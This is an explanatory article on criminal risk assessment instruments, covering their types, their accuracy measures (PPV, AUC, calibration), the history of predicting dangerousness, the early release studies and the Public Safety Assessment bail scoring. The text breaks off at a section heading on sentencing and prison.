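# Predicting dangerous people: risk assessment instruments, their accuracy limits, and the comparison with AI capability evaluations

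## What is a risk assessment instrument, and how are its errors counted?

A risk assessment instrument is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person into a score or category for the chance of a future offence. Judges consult these instruments when setting bail or sentencing, parole boards when considering a prisoner's release, and probation services when deciding how closely to supervise someone. Courts also use them in civil commitment, the procedure for confining a person as dangerous outside the criminal process. The facts are mostly ordinary ones, such as age, past convictions, drug use, work and housing. The result is a number, a percentage or a word such as "high", and an official then has to decide how to act on it.

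Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, adopt a definition of risk assessment as the use of risk factors to estimate how likely an outcome is in a population. Under that definition, a risk factor is anything that precedes the outcome and correlates with it, whether or not it causes the outcome. So "a 30% risk" means that about 30 in every 100 people with similar answers went on to offend. No instrument shows that a named person will commit a crime. Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025), British officials who build such tools, write in *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* that nobody can predict a serious violent offence with high certainty, only that the risk is higher for some people than for others.

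### From opinion to formula

For decades psychologists classified risk assessment methods as either "clinical" or "actuarial", a distinction Paul Meehl drew in 1954. Skeem and Monahan think too many newer methods fit neither category, so they place methods on a continuum according to how many of the four steps in an assessment follow a written rule. Every assessor has to choose the risk factors, measure them in the person being assessed, combine the measurements and state a final level of risk.

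In unstructured clinical opinion, a psychiatrist or psychologist interviews the person, reads the file and gives a view. This is hardly an instrument, but it is the main alternative to using one. Its advantages, according to *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*, are that it is quick, flexible and fitted to the individual. The same paper points out that a clinician may well follow some structure, but that the structure varies between clinicians and perhaps between patients. This variation makes the method very hard to check. Slobogin (2026), in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, observes that clinicians do not, and usually cannot, follow up their own predictions, so the individual expert has no error rate to show a court.

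Structured professional judgement sets rules for the first two steps. The assessor rates a set list of factors and then decides the risk level personally. The leading example is the HCR-20 (Historical-Clinical-Risk Management-20), whose 20 factors cover the person's history, present mental state and future circumstances. In the version that Skeem and Monahan describe, the assessor rates each factor 0 if absent, 1 if possibly present and 2 if definitely present. The manual advises against adding up the ratings, on the view that an assessor can reasonably call someone high risk because of a single factor.

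Skeem and Monahan report that most studies comparing the HCR-20 with other instruments still added up the ratings and used the total scores. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*, a review of how researchers have studied the tool, finds that the usual study design supports it as an actuarial scale but provides limited evidence for it as a form of structured judgement. An accuracy figure for the HCR-20 may therefore describe a practice that its manual discourages.

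Risk-and-needs inventories also fix the rule for combining factors. The standard example is the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), developed in Canada. It belongs to the risk-need-responsivity school, which Martínez-Garay (2023), in *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence*, traces largely to Andrews and Bonta. Its proponents hold that services should concentrate on higher-risk people, address the needs that contribute to their offending, and suit the programme to how each person responds. An inventory of this kind therefore covers present problems as well as past crimes. The total score places the person in a low, medium or high band, but the developers want a professional to review it before it becomes final, for the good reason that a factor too rare to have entered the statistics may still matter a great deal in one case. Skeem and Monahan counter that clinicians may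 see "rare" factors too often, and that little research shows how often clinicians alter a score or why.

An actuarial instrument uses fixed rules to turn ratings of a person into a result. The developers choose the items for their statistical association with reoffending and weight each one in advance. The assessor adds up the points and looks up the total in a table that shows how often earlier people with similar totals offended. The best-known forensic example is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), whose developers want it to replace clinical practice rather than supplement it. Rating an item may still call for clinical skill and judgement.

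Machine-learned scores are actuarial in the same sense, because a trained program gives the same score to the same answers every time. But the developer of a points scale typically settles on a short list of items, while a learning program can search many variables and work out the weights and combinations itself. Setchi and colleagues, working at the Ministry of Justice, assembled more than 1,500 numerical variables on 274,811 people in the prison and probation caseload and compared three types of model on them. They suggested that the ministry consider "explainable boosting machines", which build a score out of contributions that a reader can inspect one at a time. These models were only for research, and the serious-violence predictor that the probation service uses is a logistic regression, an older statistical method that weights each item and converts the weighted sum into a probability.

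| Family | Example | What goes in | What fixes the risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured clinical opinion | A psychiatrist's report | Whatever the clinician thinks relevant | The clinician |
| Structured professional judgement | HCR-20 | 20 rated factors, plus the details of the case | The assessor, without a formula |
| Risk-and-needs inventory | LSI-R | Criminal history and present needs | A total score, open to professional review |
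| Actuarial instrument | VRAG | A short list of items with preset weights | The formula |
| Machine-learned score | Ministry of Justice research models | Many variables from official records | The trained model |

Deciding what happens to a person is separate from setting their risk level, and officials normally make that decision themselves. Setchi and colleagues say that in the prison and probation service actuarial scores are "never the sole determinant" of a decision. The Parole Board's *Risk Assessment Guidance* (2024), written for the panels that decide on release in England and Wales, tells members to anchor their thinking on any structured assessment in the file. They should then analyse the prisoner's past behaviour, consider risk and protective factors, and attend to how the prisoner now talks about the offending. The guidance states that a panel doing this is making its own discretionary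 assessment.

Some instruments combine these families. The Offender Assessment System (OASys), which prison and probation staff in England and Wales complete, is a structured professional judgement tool that includes several calculated scores. One of these, the Offender Group Reconviction Score, uses unchanging facts to predict proven reoffending within one or two years, according to the Prison Reform Trust, a British charity. Other OASys predictors start from that score and add an officer's answers on topics such as accommodation, drug misuse, temper control and attitudes, according to the campaign group Statewatch. The resulting percentages can therefore depend partly on one officer's impression of someone's attitude.

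### Fixed facts and changeable ones

The items on these lists are either static or dynamic. The Parole Board describes static factors as those that will not change, such as the number of previous convictions or the age at the first one. Dynamic factors, such as drug use, attitudes and poor problem-solving, can change through treatment, education or growing up. Some dynamic factors, such as core beliefs, change slowly, while others, such as being drunk or angry, can come and go within an evening.

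If an instrument uses only static items, years of good conduct barely change the score, apart from any credit for getting older. Skeem and Monahan give the example of a parole board, which can advise a prisoner to learn job skills but not to undo an old assault.

Researchers disagree about whether adding more changeable items improves an instrument. Christopher Baird argued in 2009 that such items weaken an equation that already predicts well enough from past behaviour. Don Andrews, one of the LSI-R's creators, disputed Baird's data and replied that a broader tool can predict just as well. Skeem and Monahan think the choice depends on the instrument's purpose. For a one-off decision, where the estimate can't be revised later, they would use whatever predicts most efficiently. For a period of supervision, they see a case for including risk factors that an officer can help change, provided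 that someone then works on them.

A risk factor is defined only as a correlate of reoffending, so changing it may not reduce the risk. If drug use and reoffending both result from a chaotic life, for example, treating the drug use would improve the score without making the person less dangerous. To justify a changeable item as a target for treatment, researchers have to show that changing it reduces offending. Skeem and Monahan found little direct evidence of this, even for well-validated instruments.

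### A thousand people and a flag

The simplest way to check whether an instrument works is to sort people by how it rated them and by what they later did. In an invented group of 1,000 people leaving prison, 200 reoffend within two years. The base rate, the share of a population that has the outcome within a stated period, is 20%. An instrument flags 320 people as high risk: 120 of the 200 who reoffend and 200 of the 800 who do not.

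| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 120 (true positives) | 200 (false positives) | 320 |
| Not flagged | 80 (false negatives) | 600 (true negatives) | 680 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Each column gives one measure of the instrument. Sensitivity is the share of people who offend that the instrument flagged, which is 120 out of 200, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of people who do not offend that it flagged, which is 200 out of 800, or 25%. Researchers often report specificity instead, the share of people who do not offend that it left unflagged, which here is 75%.

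Each row shows how often people with the same result, flagged or unflagged, go on to offend, which is what an official with one person's file wants to know. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to offend, which is 120 out of 320, or 37.5%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not, which is 600 out of 680, or about 88%.

People often confuse the columns with the rows. A false positive rate of 25% means that a quarter of the people who did not reoffend were flagged, not that a quarter of the flags were mistakes. In this example, 200 of the 320 flags were mistakes, which is 62.5%. Even specialists make this error: Slobogin, in an otherwise careful article, describes the false positive rate as the rate at which people designated high risk do not reoffend, which is the 62.5% figure.

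The 88% needs the most careful reading. Since 800 of the 1,000 people will not reoffend, an official with no instrument could declare everyone safe and be right 80% of the time. The instrument raises this to 88% among the people it clears, so just under 12% of them reoffend, compared with 20% of the whole group. Similarly, declaring everyone dangerous would be right 20% of the time, and the PPV of 37.5% is nearly double that. A flag is therefore informative, though most flagged people still do not reoffend.

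The blanket "no" also shows why the percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure of an instrument. The instrument classifies 720 of the 1,000 people correctly, while an official who has no instrument and answers "no" for everyone gets 800 right. Slobogin puts the error of a blanket "no" at only 5% to 20% for violent offending, depending on the group, but dismisses the rule as useless to a legal system that wants to find the riskiest people. He is right, so an instrument is useful only if it can distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people, and an accuracy of 80% or 90% is no evidence that it can.

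The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Here it is 60% divided by 25%, or 2.4, so a person who will reoffend is 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as a person who will not. Multiplying the odds of reoffending before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds before the flag are 200 to 800, or 0.25, so the odds after it are 0.6. That is a probability of 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5%, which is the PPV. The same instrument would have a lower PPV in a group with a lower base rate, because the odds before the flag would be lower.

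That calculation assumes that the likelihood ratio is the same in every group. Singh (2013), in *Predictive Validity Performance Indicators in Violence Risk Assessment*, warns that it may not be. When an instrument is reasonably accurate, its sensitivity tends to rise and its specificity tends to fall as the base rate increases, although textbooks imply that both are fixed. The shift follows no exact formula, so the odds calculation is a good approximation but not exact.

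Singh also divides 1 by the PPV to get the number of flagged people whom the authorities would have to detain to prevent one person's reoffending. In the example this number is about 2.7, so about three of every eight people detained would have reoffended. Whether that is too many people to detain is, as Singh says, a moral question, and the statistics in the table can't settle it.

### Moving the line

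Most instruments produce a range of scores, and somebody has to choose the score at which "high risk" begins. Suppose the flag above uses a middle cut-off, and a stricter and a looser cut-off give these results for the same 1,000 people.

| Cut-off | Reoffenders flagged (of 200) | Others flagged (of 800) | Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV | Negative predictive value | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
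| Strict | 60 | 60 | 30% | 7.5% | 50% | 84% | 4.0 |
| Middling | 120 | 200 | 60% | 25% | 37.5% | 88% | 2.4 |
| Loose | 160 | 400 | 80% | 50% | 29% | 91% | 1.6 |

All three rows use the same instrument. Raising the cut-off flags far fewer harmless people but misses most future offenders. Real instruments show the same trade-off. *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women incarcerated for serious violent offences*, an Australian study, tested two cut-offs on a relative of the LSI-R. Raising the cut-off from 19 points to 29 reduced the false positive rate for violent reoffending within 360 days from about 80% to about 27%, but sensitivity also fell, from 95% to 76%. Choosing the cut-off is a policy decision, and in Virginia the legislature made it in the state's law on sexually violent predators, which names both the instrument and the score a case must reach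 to go further.

### Ranking people and stating probabilities

Each cut-off gives a different pair of error rates, so researchers usually summarize them all with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". They plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at every cut-off and measure the area beneath the line. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. The three cut-offs in the table give an AUC of about 0.72.

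An AUC measures only how well an instrument ranks people by risk. An AUC of 0.72 therefore does not mean that 72% of predictions are right, or that 72% of flagged people reoffend. Singh illustrates this with an invented study of Static-99, an actuarial instrument for men convicted of sexual offences, in which high risk begins at 6 points. Of 100 released men, one reoffends. He had scored 5, and the other 99 had scored 4 or less. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1.00, yet the instrument rated nobody high risk. In a less extreme example from Martínez-Garay, two tools both have an AUC of 0.75, but people in the high-risk group reoffend at a rate of 15% on one and 50% on the other. A judge who knows only the AUC cannot tell how likely a person in the high-risk group is to reoffend.

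The judge also needs the instrument to be well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities agree with the rates later observed. An instrument's calibration can be poor even if it ranks people correctly, as the invented instrument can illustrate. Its three cut-offs divide the 1,000 people into four bands, with reoffending rates of 50%, 30%, 17% and 9% from highest to lowest. If the manual gives those figures, the instrument is well calibrated. Suppose it gives 80%, 50%, 35% and 20% instead. The order of the bands is the same, so the AUC is still 0.72, but the manual now implies 368 reoffenders where there were 200. A judge who relies on it will think nearly everyone far more dangerous than they are.

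Researchers can express that gap as the ratio of expected to observed reoffenders, here 1.84, with 1 as the ideal. They can also use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an offence, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. The invented instrument scores 0.142 with the correct figures and 0.174 with the inflated ones. Assigning everyone the base rate of 20% would score 0.160, which is better than the inflated figures. An instrument can therefore rank people quite well and still give less accurate probabilities than the base rate alone.

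Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, reviewed 36 validation studies and found only two that reported calibration, both on Static-99. In one, with 17,455 men, the instrument predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other, the ratio was 1.3, but that study had only 475 men, and its margin of error included perfect calibration (a ratio of 1).

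Calibration can also worsen over time. If a jurisdiction's crime rate falls, or its police make fewer arrests, the percentages in an old manual become too high, though the ranking may remain accurate. Slobogin therefore argues for regular independent audits. He also notes that calibration can generally be measured only for actuarial instruments. If an assessor using structured judgement reports "high risk" without a probability, there is no figure to compare with the observed rate.

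### What counts as reoffending

All of these figures depend on the column headings, "reoffended" and "did not reoffend", but researchers almost never observe reoffending directly. They count a recorded event, usually an arrest, a charge or a conviction, within a set period. Someone who commits a burglary and is never caught is counted as a non-reoffender, and if the instrument had flagged him, he is counted as a false positive. In studies that count arrests, an innocent person who is arrested is wrongly counted as a reoffender. Arrest records also have biases of their own.

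Different studies also count different events. Among the LSI-R studies that Fazel and colleagues collected, one followed men in Germany for five years and counted reimprisonment, while another followed men in the United States for 12 months and counted rearrest. The choice of event can change the base rate a lot. Setchi and colleagues cite official figures for adults in England and Wales who left custody or received a non-custodial conviction, a reprimand or a warning between April and June 2023. Within a year, 27.3% had a new proven offence, but only 5.7% had one involving violence against the person. The base rate for a tool that predicts any proven reoffending is therefore almost five times the base rate for a tool that predicts violence in the same people.

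The recorded event also does not always match the question the official has to decide. Slobogin points out that many commitment and sentencing laws require a risk of serious violence, while developers often build instruments to predict any new crime, or violence defined to include simple assault. Follow-up periods of several years are also a poor fit for pretrial detention, which is usually far shorter. For the Parole Board, the follow-up period is too short. Its test for release is whether the prisoner would pose, at any time, more than a minimal risk of serious harm to the public, while the reconviction score in the prisoner's file covers any proven offence, including shoplifting, and only within two years.

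## Where did the idea of the dangerous individual come from, and how did early predictions turn out?

Nineteenth-century psychiatrists claimed that danger was a quality of particular people, and that a trained observer could detect it before they did anything. In his 1978 lecture on the "dangerous individual", collected in *Politics, Philosophy, Culture*, the French philosopher Michel Foucault traces how this idea entered the courts. A risk assessment instrument, by contrast, gives a rate for a group of similar people.

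### From the act to the person

Foucault begins with a Paris trial in the 1970s, in which a man had admitted five rapes but would not explain himself, and the judge kept pressing him to analyse his own urges. Foucault argues that the confession would have been enough under the penal codes of around 1800. A court then needed only a law, a violation and a responsible party, and it based the punishment on the act. By the 1970s, the judge also wanted to know what kind of person the accused was.

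Foucault dates the change to a handful of killings between 1800 and 1835 that had no apparent motive. In one, a Paris servant named Henriette Cornier persuaded a neighbour to leave a small daughter with her, then cut off the child's head. She had shown no sign of madness, had prepared the act and made no attempt to hide it, but she could not say why she had done it. Psychiatrists explained such cases as "homicidal monomania", an insanity whose only symptom was the crime itself. Foucault calls this illness entirely fictitious but useful to psychiatrists, who were then trying to establish a right to confine patients. If madness could stay invisible until the patient killed someone, only a specialist could hope to spot it.

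Judges mostly rejected the diagnosis. But prison was now supposed to reform offenders, so courts had to know what in an offender needed reforming, and they couldn't tell this from a crime committed without a reason. Foucault argues that this is why judges kept asking for psychiatric advice, even though they often refused to accept it.

Psychiatrists had given up monomania by about 1870 and replaced it with "degeneration", a supposed hereditary decline that they could use to explain petty theft as easily as murder. In the 1870s the Italian physician Cesare Lombroso argued that some offenders were "born criminals", throwbacks to an earlier stage of human evolution who could be recognized by their physical traits. Members of the school of criminal anthropology that formed around him wanted courts to consider how dangerous the accused was instead of whether he had acted freely. They proposed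 permanent removal (by death or confinement) for some offenders, temporary removal with treatment for others, and sterilization or castration as a partial measure. At the school's second congress, in 1889, one speaker wanted a commission of medical experts to decide cases instead of the judge.

The biology was soon discredited. Foucault argues that the legal idea of the dangerous individual survived because civil law had already separated liability from fault. Nineteenth-century factories and railways injured people without anyone being clearly at fault, and jurists responded by making companies liable for the risks they created. Penal theorists could then hold an offender answerable for being a risk, whether or not he had freely chosen to do wrong. Foucault thinks the Belgian jurist Adolphe Prins probably introduced the term "dangerous being" in 1905.

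Foucault presents the link to accident law as a hypothesis, and the lecture offers little direct evidence for it. He is clearer about why he objects to the outcome, which is that punishing people as dangerous gives society rights over them because of what they are. He concedes that a justice system concerned only with acts is probably utopian, and that laws on repeat offenders and conditional release had long taken the person into account. His account is also mostly about doctors and jurists. According to *Dangerousness and the dangerous individual in French historiography*, social historians have since the late 2000s studied topics he gave little attention, including the patients' own point of view.

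### From a trait to a profile

In *From dangerousness to risk*, the sociologist Robert Castel (1991) argues that the older idea of dangerousness is paradoxical, because calling someone dangerous asserts a quality they have now, but the only proof is an act that may never happen. Strictly, he says, there can only be "imputations of dangerousness". The uncertainty also pushed psychiatrists toward confinement, since they would be blamed if they released a man who then killed, but nobody would find out if they confined a harmless one.

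Confinement was a crude form of prevention, because doctors had to diagnose people one at a time and no state could afford to lock up everyone it suspected. Castel credits Bénédict Morel, a mid-nineteenth-century French psychiatrist, with seeing an alternative. Morel linked the frequency of mental illness among the poor to drink, housing and malnutrition, and wanted the authorities to watch whole groups. He had no technique for this and could only suggest extending the treatment that individual patients already received.

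Castel writes that by the 1970s administrators had a technique for flagging people by combinations of risk factors. His example is GAMIN, a French system that began in 1976 and examined every infant three times by the age of two. It recorded the mother's illnesses and social facts such as whether she was unmarried, a minor or foreign. A certain number of these factors triggered an automatic alert, and a social worker then visited the family to check whether there was any real danger. Castel argues that this kind of risk comes from a combination of abstract factors, not from a danger embodied in a particular person. He expected specialists to lose authority to the managers who ran such systems.

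Castel was writing about psychiatry and social work, but American parole boards had begun using statistical prediction much earlier. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess compared the records of men paroled in Illinois and gave each man a point for every fact in his favour, so that a board could look up how often men with similar totals had broken parole. Predicting violence proved harder than predicting parole failure. John Monahan's 1970s review, *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*, describes two Californian attempts that Ernst Wenk and colleagues reported in 1972. One scale identified a small group of offenders who were three times as likely as the average parolee to commit a violent act, yet 86% of the group committed none. The other attempt used case histories and psychiatric reports to classify one in five of some 7,000 parolees as "potentially aggressive". Over the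 next year, that group's rate of violent crime was 3.1 per 1,000, compared with 2.8 among the rest.

In 1992, Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon named the wider change "the new penology". (Simon had discussed the dangerous-individual essay with Foucault as a doctoral student at Berkeley; their 1983 conversation appears in *Danger, Crime and Rights* (2017).) Feeley and Simon argued that during the 1970s and 1980s, American officials had begun to describe offenders in terms of probability instead of moral character, to aim at managing groups efficiently with less hope of reforming anyone, and to adopt techniques suited to these aims, such as electronic monitoring, low-cost custody without services, and statistical prediction.

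These claims describe how officials think and what they want, but don't address whether the predictions are accurate. The older idea of dangerousness has not disappeared. Even under GAMIN, someone had to visit and make a decision about an individual family. In *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*, Henry Steadman (2000) described a radical shift among researchers from classifying people as dangerous or not to estimating degrees of probability. He was not at all sure how far judges had followed, since they still have to either commit a person or release him.

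### The patients whom the courts released

Psychiatrists became the official predictors of danger because of changes in commitment law, not because they were good at prediction. The sociologist Steadman gives the history in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior*. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, an American doctor could commit someone to an asylum by signing a slip of paper. Courts and legislatures tried to limit that power by requiring that the patient be dangerous, so psychiatrists who wanted to admit a patient had to predict danger. Their mistakes then stayed hidden because, as Castel argues, a patient in a locked ward has little chance to prove the prediction wrong.

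New York kept a prisoner named Johnnie Baxstrom in a hospital for the criminally insane after his maximum sentence ran out. In 1966 the US Supreme Court held in *Baxstrom v. Herold* that the state had denied him equal protection of the law by detaining him without a new hearing on whether he was still dangerous. New York then moved 967 patients from its maximum-security hospitals to ordinary civil ones. The receiving hospitals were nervous enough to set up secure wards and arrange judo training for staff.

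Steadman and his colleague Joseph Cocozza followed these patients for about four and a half years. They counted any physical attack on another person, in hospital or outside, that was not self-defence, even if it caused no injury. Steadman reports that 20% of the patients were assaultive by this broad measure. Only 24 of the 967 went back to a secure hospital between 1966 and 1970.

The results were similar among patients who left hospital altogether. Monahan reports that of 121 patients followed for an average of two and a half years, nine were convicted of a crime, and only one conviction was for violence. In a separate analysis of 98 released patients, Steadman and Cocozza found that 20 had been arrested. Many of those arrests were for offenses like drunkenness or vagrancy, so the researchers looked at what each patient had done, and included violence that led back to hospital instead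 of to jail. By that measure, 14 of the 98 had been violent.

A similar 1971 ruling in Pennsylvania, in the *Dixon* case, freed 438 patients. Terence Thornberry and Joseph Jacoby found that 14% of them injured someone within four years.

Harry Kozol's study in Massachusetts differed because his team made a deliberate prediction about each person. Over ten years, at least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker independently examined each of nearly 600 offenders, most of them convicted of sexual offences, and compiled a full case history. The team recommended 386 patients for release, and courts released another 49 against its advice. Over about five years, 8% of those recommended for release committed a serious assault, compared with 35% of those released against advice. Kozol concluded that dangerousness could be reliably diagnosed, but even after such extensive examination,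 his team was wrong about two out of three of the 49 people it had called dangerous.

### "No more than one out of three"

In 1981 Monahan drew these studies together in a book, *The Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*. *Assessing the Risk of Violence* (Mossman, 2000) quotes its conclusion that, in the best research then available, psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one of three predictions of violence. Monahan limited this conclusion to predictions over several years about institutionalized people who had already been violent and had been diagnosed with mental illness. The figure is a positive predictive value, so it does not count the patients who clinicians correctly predicted would not be violent.

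Two years later the Supreme Court considered the finding in *Barefoot v. Estelle*. Texas law made a death sentence depend on whether the jury expected the defendant to be violent again, and two psychiatrists who had never examined Thomas Barefoot had testified that he would be. The majority allowed the testimony, reasoning that cross-examination and opposing experts would expose its weaknesses to the jury. Both sides relied on Monahan. The majority called him the leading thinker on the subject, while Justice Blackmun, dissenting, objected that testimony of this kind "is wrong two times out of three".

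Neither opinion had evidence about the testimony at issue. Monahan's figure came from mental patients whom clinicians had usually examined or treated, so it does not directly measure the accuracy of predictions about a capital defendant whom the expert has never met. There is no obvious reason why skipping the examination would make a prediction better, so the majority was relying heavily on the jury's ability to discount the testimony.

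### Did the releases test a prediction?

The *Baxstrom* result is often told as a failure of psychiatric skill, but there are good reasons to doubt that it measured skill at all. The patients had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals, and many were middle-aged or older by the time they moved. Age mattered a great deal. Among the 98 released patients, 36 were under 50 and had a more serious criminal record, and 11 of them were violent. Of the other 62, three were. A psychiatrist who thought a man of 30 dangerous might have been right at the time, and the patient might have outgrown the danger before anyone let him out. (Steadman and Cocozza chose these two factors after seeing the results, so the gap would probably be smaller in a new group.)

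It is also unclear to what extent clinicians had made considered predictions of violence. Steadman says that two psychiatrists had signed commitment papers declaring each *Baxstrom* patient mentally ill and dangerous, so each had been assessed in some form. But a signature on a form can be routine, and the court objected that nobody had held a fresh hearing. Mossman points out that Monahan's review typically treated a clinician's advice against release as a prediction of violence. Clinicians may oppose release for other reasons, such as a patient's need for further treatment.

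All the *Baxstrom* and *Dixon* patients counted as dangerous, so these studies also lack a comparison group of patients who had been cleared. The other main studies have one, but their results conflict.

| Study | Follow-up | Outcome counted | Called dangerous | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Baxstrom*, New York | about 4½ years | Any assault | 20% | No such group |
| *Dixon*, Pennsylvania | 4 years | Injury to another person | 14% | No such group |
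| Kozol, Massachusetts | about 5 years | Serious assault | 35% | 8% |
| Patuxent Institution, Maryland | 3 years | Any new offence | 39–46% | 7% |
| Defendants unfit for trial, New York | 3 years | Arrest for violence | 14% | 16% |

The last row is the strongest evidence against psychiatrists' predictions. Cocozza and Steadman studied men charged with serious crimes whom New York courts had found unfit to stand trial in 1971 and 1972. The men's average age was 31, and two psychiatrists had told the court whether they considered each man dangerous, so neither old age nor the lack of an individual assessment explains the result. Among the men later released, 13 of the 96 whom the psychiatrists had called dangerous (14%) were arrested for a violent crime, compared with 11 of the 70 they had called not dangerous (16%). Steadman reports small, statistically insignificant differences in both directions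 on other measures, including assaults in hospital.

Kozol's figures, by contrast, give a likelihood ratio of about 4.3 if taken at face value. Two-thirds of the team's predictions of danger were still wrong because only 11% of the patients assaulted anyone. But Steadman describes a flaw that probably makes the team look more accurate than it was. Some of the patients the team cleared had first spent years in treatment, so they were free for only 5 to 11 months before the follow-up ended. Treated patients whom the team had judged dangerous had 18 to 24 months in which to reoffend, and Kozol did not publish the time at risk for the rest of the patients.

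Mossman reanalysed four long-term studies from Monahan's review using the AUC, which does not depend on how common violence is. The values ranged from 0.48 for the New York defendants, which is no better than chance, to 0.82 for Patuxent, with Kozol at 0.76. The average was 0.67, slightly better than chance, but it is uncertain because each study supplied only one yes-or-no cut-off and Mossman had to assume the shape of the rest of the curve. The Patuxent study, which had the highest value, is also the most disputed. It counted any new offence, violent or not, and the cleared patients stayed in outpatient treatment on parole, which may have kept them from reoffending. Steadman (1980), in *Right Not To Be a False Positive*, concluded that the Patuxent staff had shown no ability to identify dangerous inmates.

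Charles Lidz, Edward Mulvey and William Gardner produced better evidence in 1993. They followed patients for six months after a visit to a psychiatric emergency room and compared the clinicians' level of concern about violence with what the patients then did. They also asked the patients about violence, which revealed incidents that never reached the police. According to Steadman's summary, the clinicians did better than chance with men but not with women, whose violence they underestimated. Gardner, Lidz and colleagues later reported in *Clinical versus actuarial predictions of violence of patients with mental illnesses* that a statistical formula produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than the clinicians had.

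## How does a score become a decision about a person?

A statistical formula may predict better than a clinician, but it produces only a number. Legislators and officials write rules that attach a consequence to each score, and they decide whether anyone may override that consequence. Several sets of these rules can apply to one person between arrest and the end of a sentence.

### Scoring a defendant for bail

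Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when a judge is deciding how to release a defendant before trial. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed this actuarial instrument to predict missed court hearings, new arrests, and new arrests for violence.

Daniel, an invented defendant, is 22. Police arrest him for punching a man outside a bar. He is already awaiting trial for shoplifting, and he missed one hearing in that case eight months ago. He has one past conviction, for a misdemeanour (an offence less serious than a felony), and has never served a jail sentence. The table shows his points under the scoring rules in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the initiative that helps courts use the instrument. A dash means the factor doesn't count towards that outcome.

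| Factor | Daniel | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| 2. Current violent offence | Yes | – | – | 2 |
| 2a. Violent offence and aged 20 or under | No | – | – | 0 |
| 3. Pending charge at arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4. Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| 5. Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| 5a. Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
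| 6. Prior violent convictions | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Missed hearings in past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| 8. Missed hearings before that | None | 0 | – | – |
| 9. Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | 4 of 7 | 7 of 13 | 4 of 7 |
| **Result** | | 4 on a scale of 1–6 | 5 on a scale of 1–6 | Violence flag |

The scaled scores come from a lookup table, and 4 or more points in the last column trigger the violence flag. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires staff to report the three results separately and prohibits calculating them by hand, because people make mistakes.

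The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) also restricts staff to official records of adult cases. They may not use anything Daniel tells them, so a good excuse for the missed hearing does not lower his score.

Three of his seven points for a new arrest come from the shoplifting charge, which nobody has proved. If the prosecutor had dropped it the day before the bar fight, his new-arrest score would be 3 instead of 5 and he would have no violence flag. The flag would also disappear if the prosecutor reduced the current charge to a non-violent one, since staff must then rescore that part. Each jurisdiction keeps its own list of violent offences, so he might be flagged in one county but not in another.

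The fixed age bands can also produce odd results. Suppose Daniel is released, turns 23, misses another hearing and is arrested on a warrant only for that. Under the manual, staff use his age at the latest arrest. His missed-hearing score rises from 4 to 5, but his new-arrest score falls from 5 to 4, because turning 23 removes two points and the second missed hearing adds only one.

### The local matrix

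The PSA doesn't tell a judge to release or detain anyone. Each jurisdiction is supposed to write a "release conditions matrix", a grid that matches the two scaled scores to a level of supervision. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* recommends that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and jail staff, among others, draw it up together. An invented county might adopt this one:

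| | New-arrest score 1–2 | New-arrest score 3–4 | New-arrest score 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed-hearing score 1–2** | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| **Missed-hearing score 3–4** | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| **Missed-hearing score 5–6** | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3 |

In this county, everyone gets reminders of court dates. Level 2 adds a monthly check for new charges, and Level 3 adds a monthly meeting with a pretrial officer. Daniel's scores of 4 and 5 put him in Level 3. A poorer neighboring county might have no pretrial officers and could reasonably put the same scores in Level 1.

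When a county has just adopted the PSA, the committee has to make these choices without knowing the local success rate for any score. In the places where researchers developed the instrument, a score of 1 corresponded to a success rate of about 90% on each scale. The guide tells officials to start with the figures from those places and revise the grid once local results come in.

The extra conditions may also have limited benefits. According to the guide, reminders improve court appearance by roughly 30% to 50%, but studies have failed to show that monitoring reduces arrests. Daniel's monthly meetings may help get him to court, but there is little reason to think they will prevent another fight.

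The grid can assign a low level to a defendant who faces a very serious charge. A man of 30 with a clean record who is charged with murder scores 1 on both scales, and his 2 points for violence are too few for a flag. Many jurisdictions therefore tell judges to consider a higher level for certain serious charges, whatever the scores. This written exception for a whole class of cases is called a policy override. A judge can also make a discretionary override in a single case, for instance after learning about the defendant's job or hearing from the victim. Because overrides are possible, the guide calls the levels "presumptive" and says they are not recommendations. It also warns that too many exceptions would undermine the rule.

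The matrix does not cover detention. According to the guide, state and federal law determine who is eligible for detention, and a judge should use the matrix only after deciding to release someone.

### Sentencing and prison

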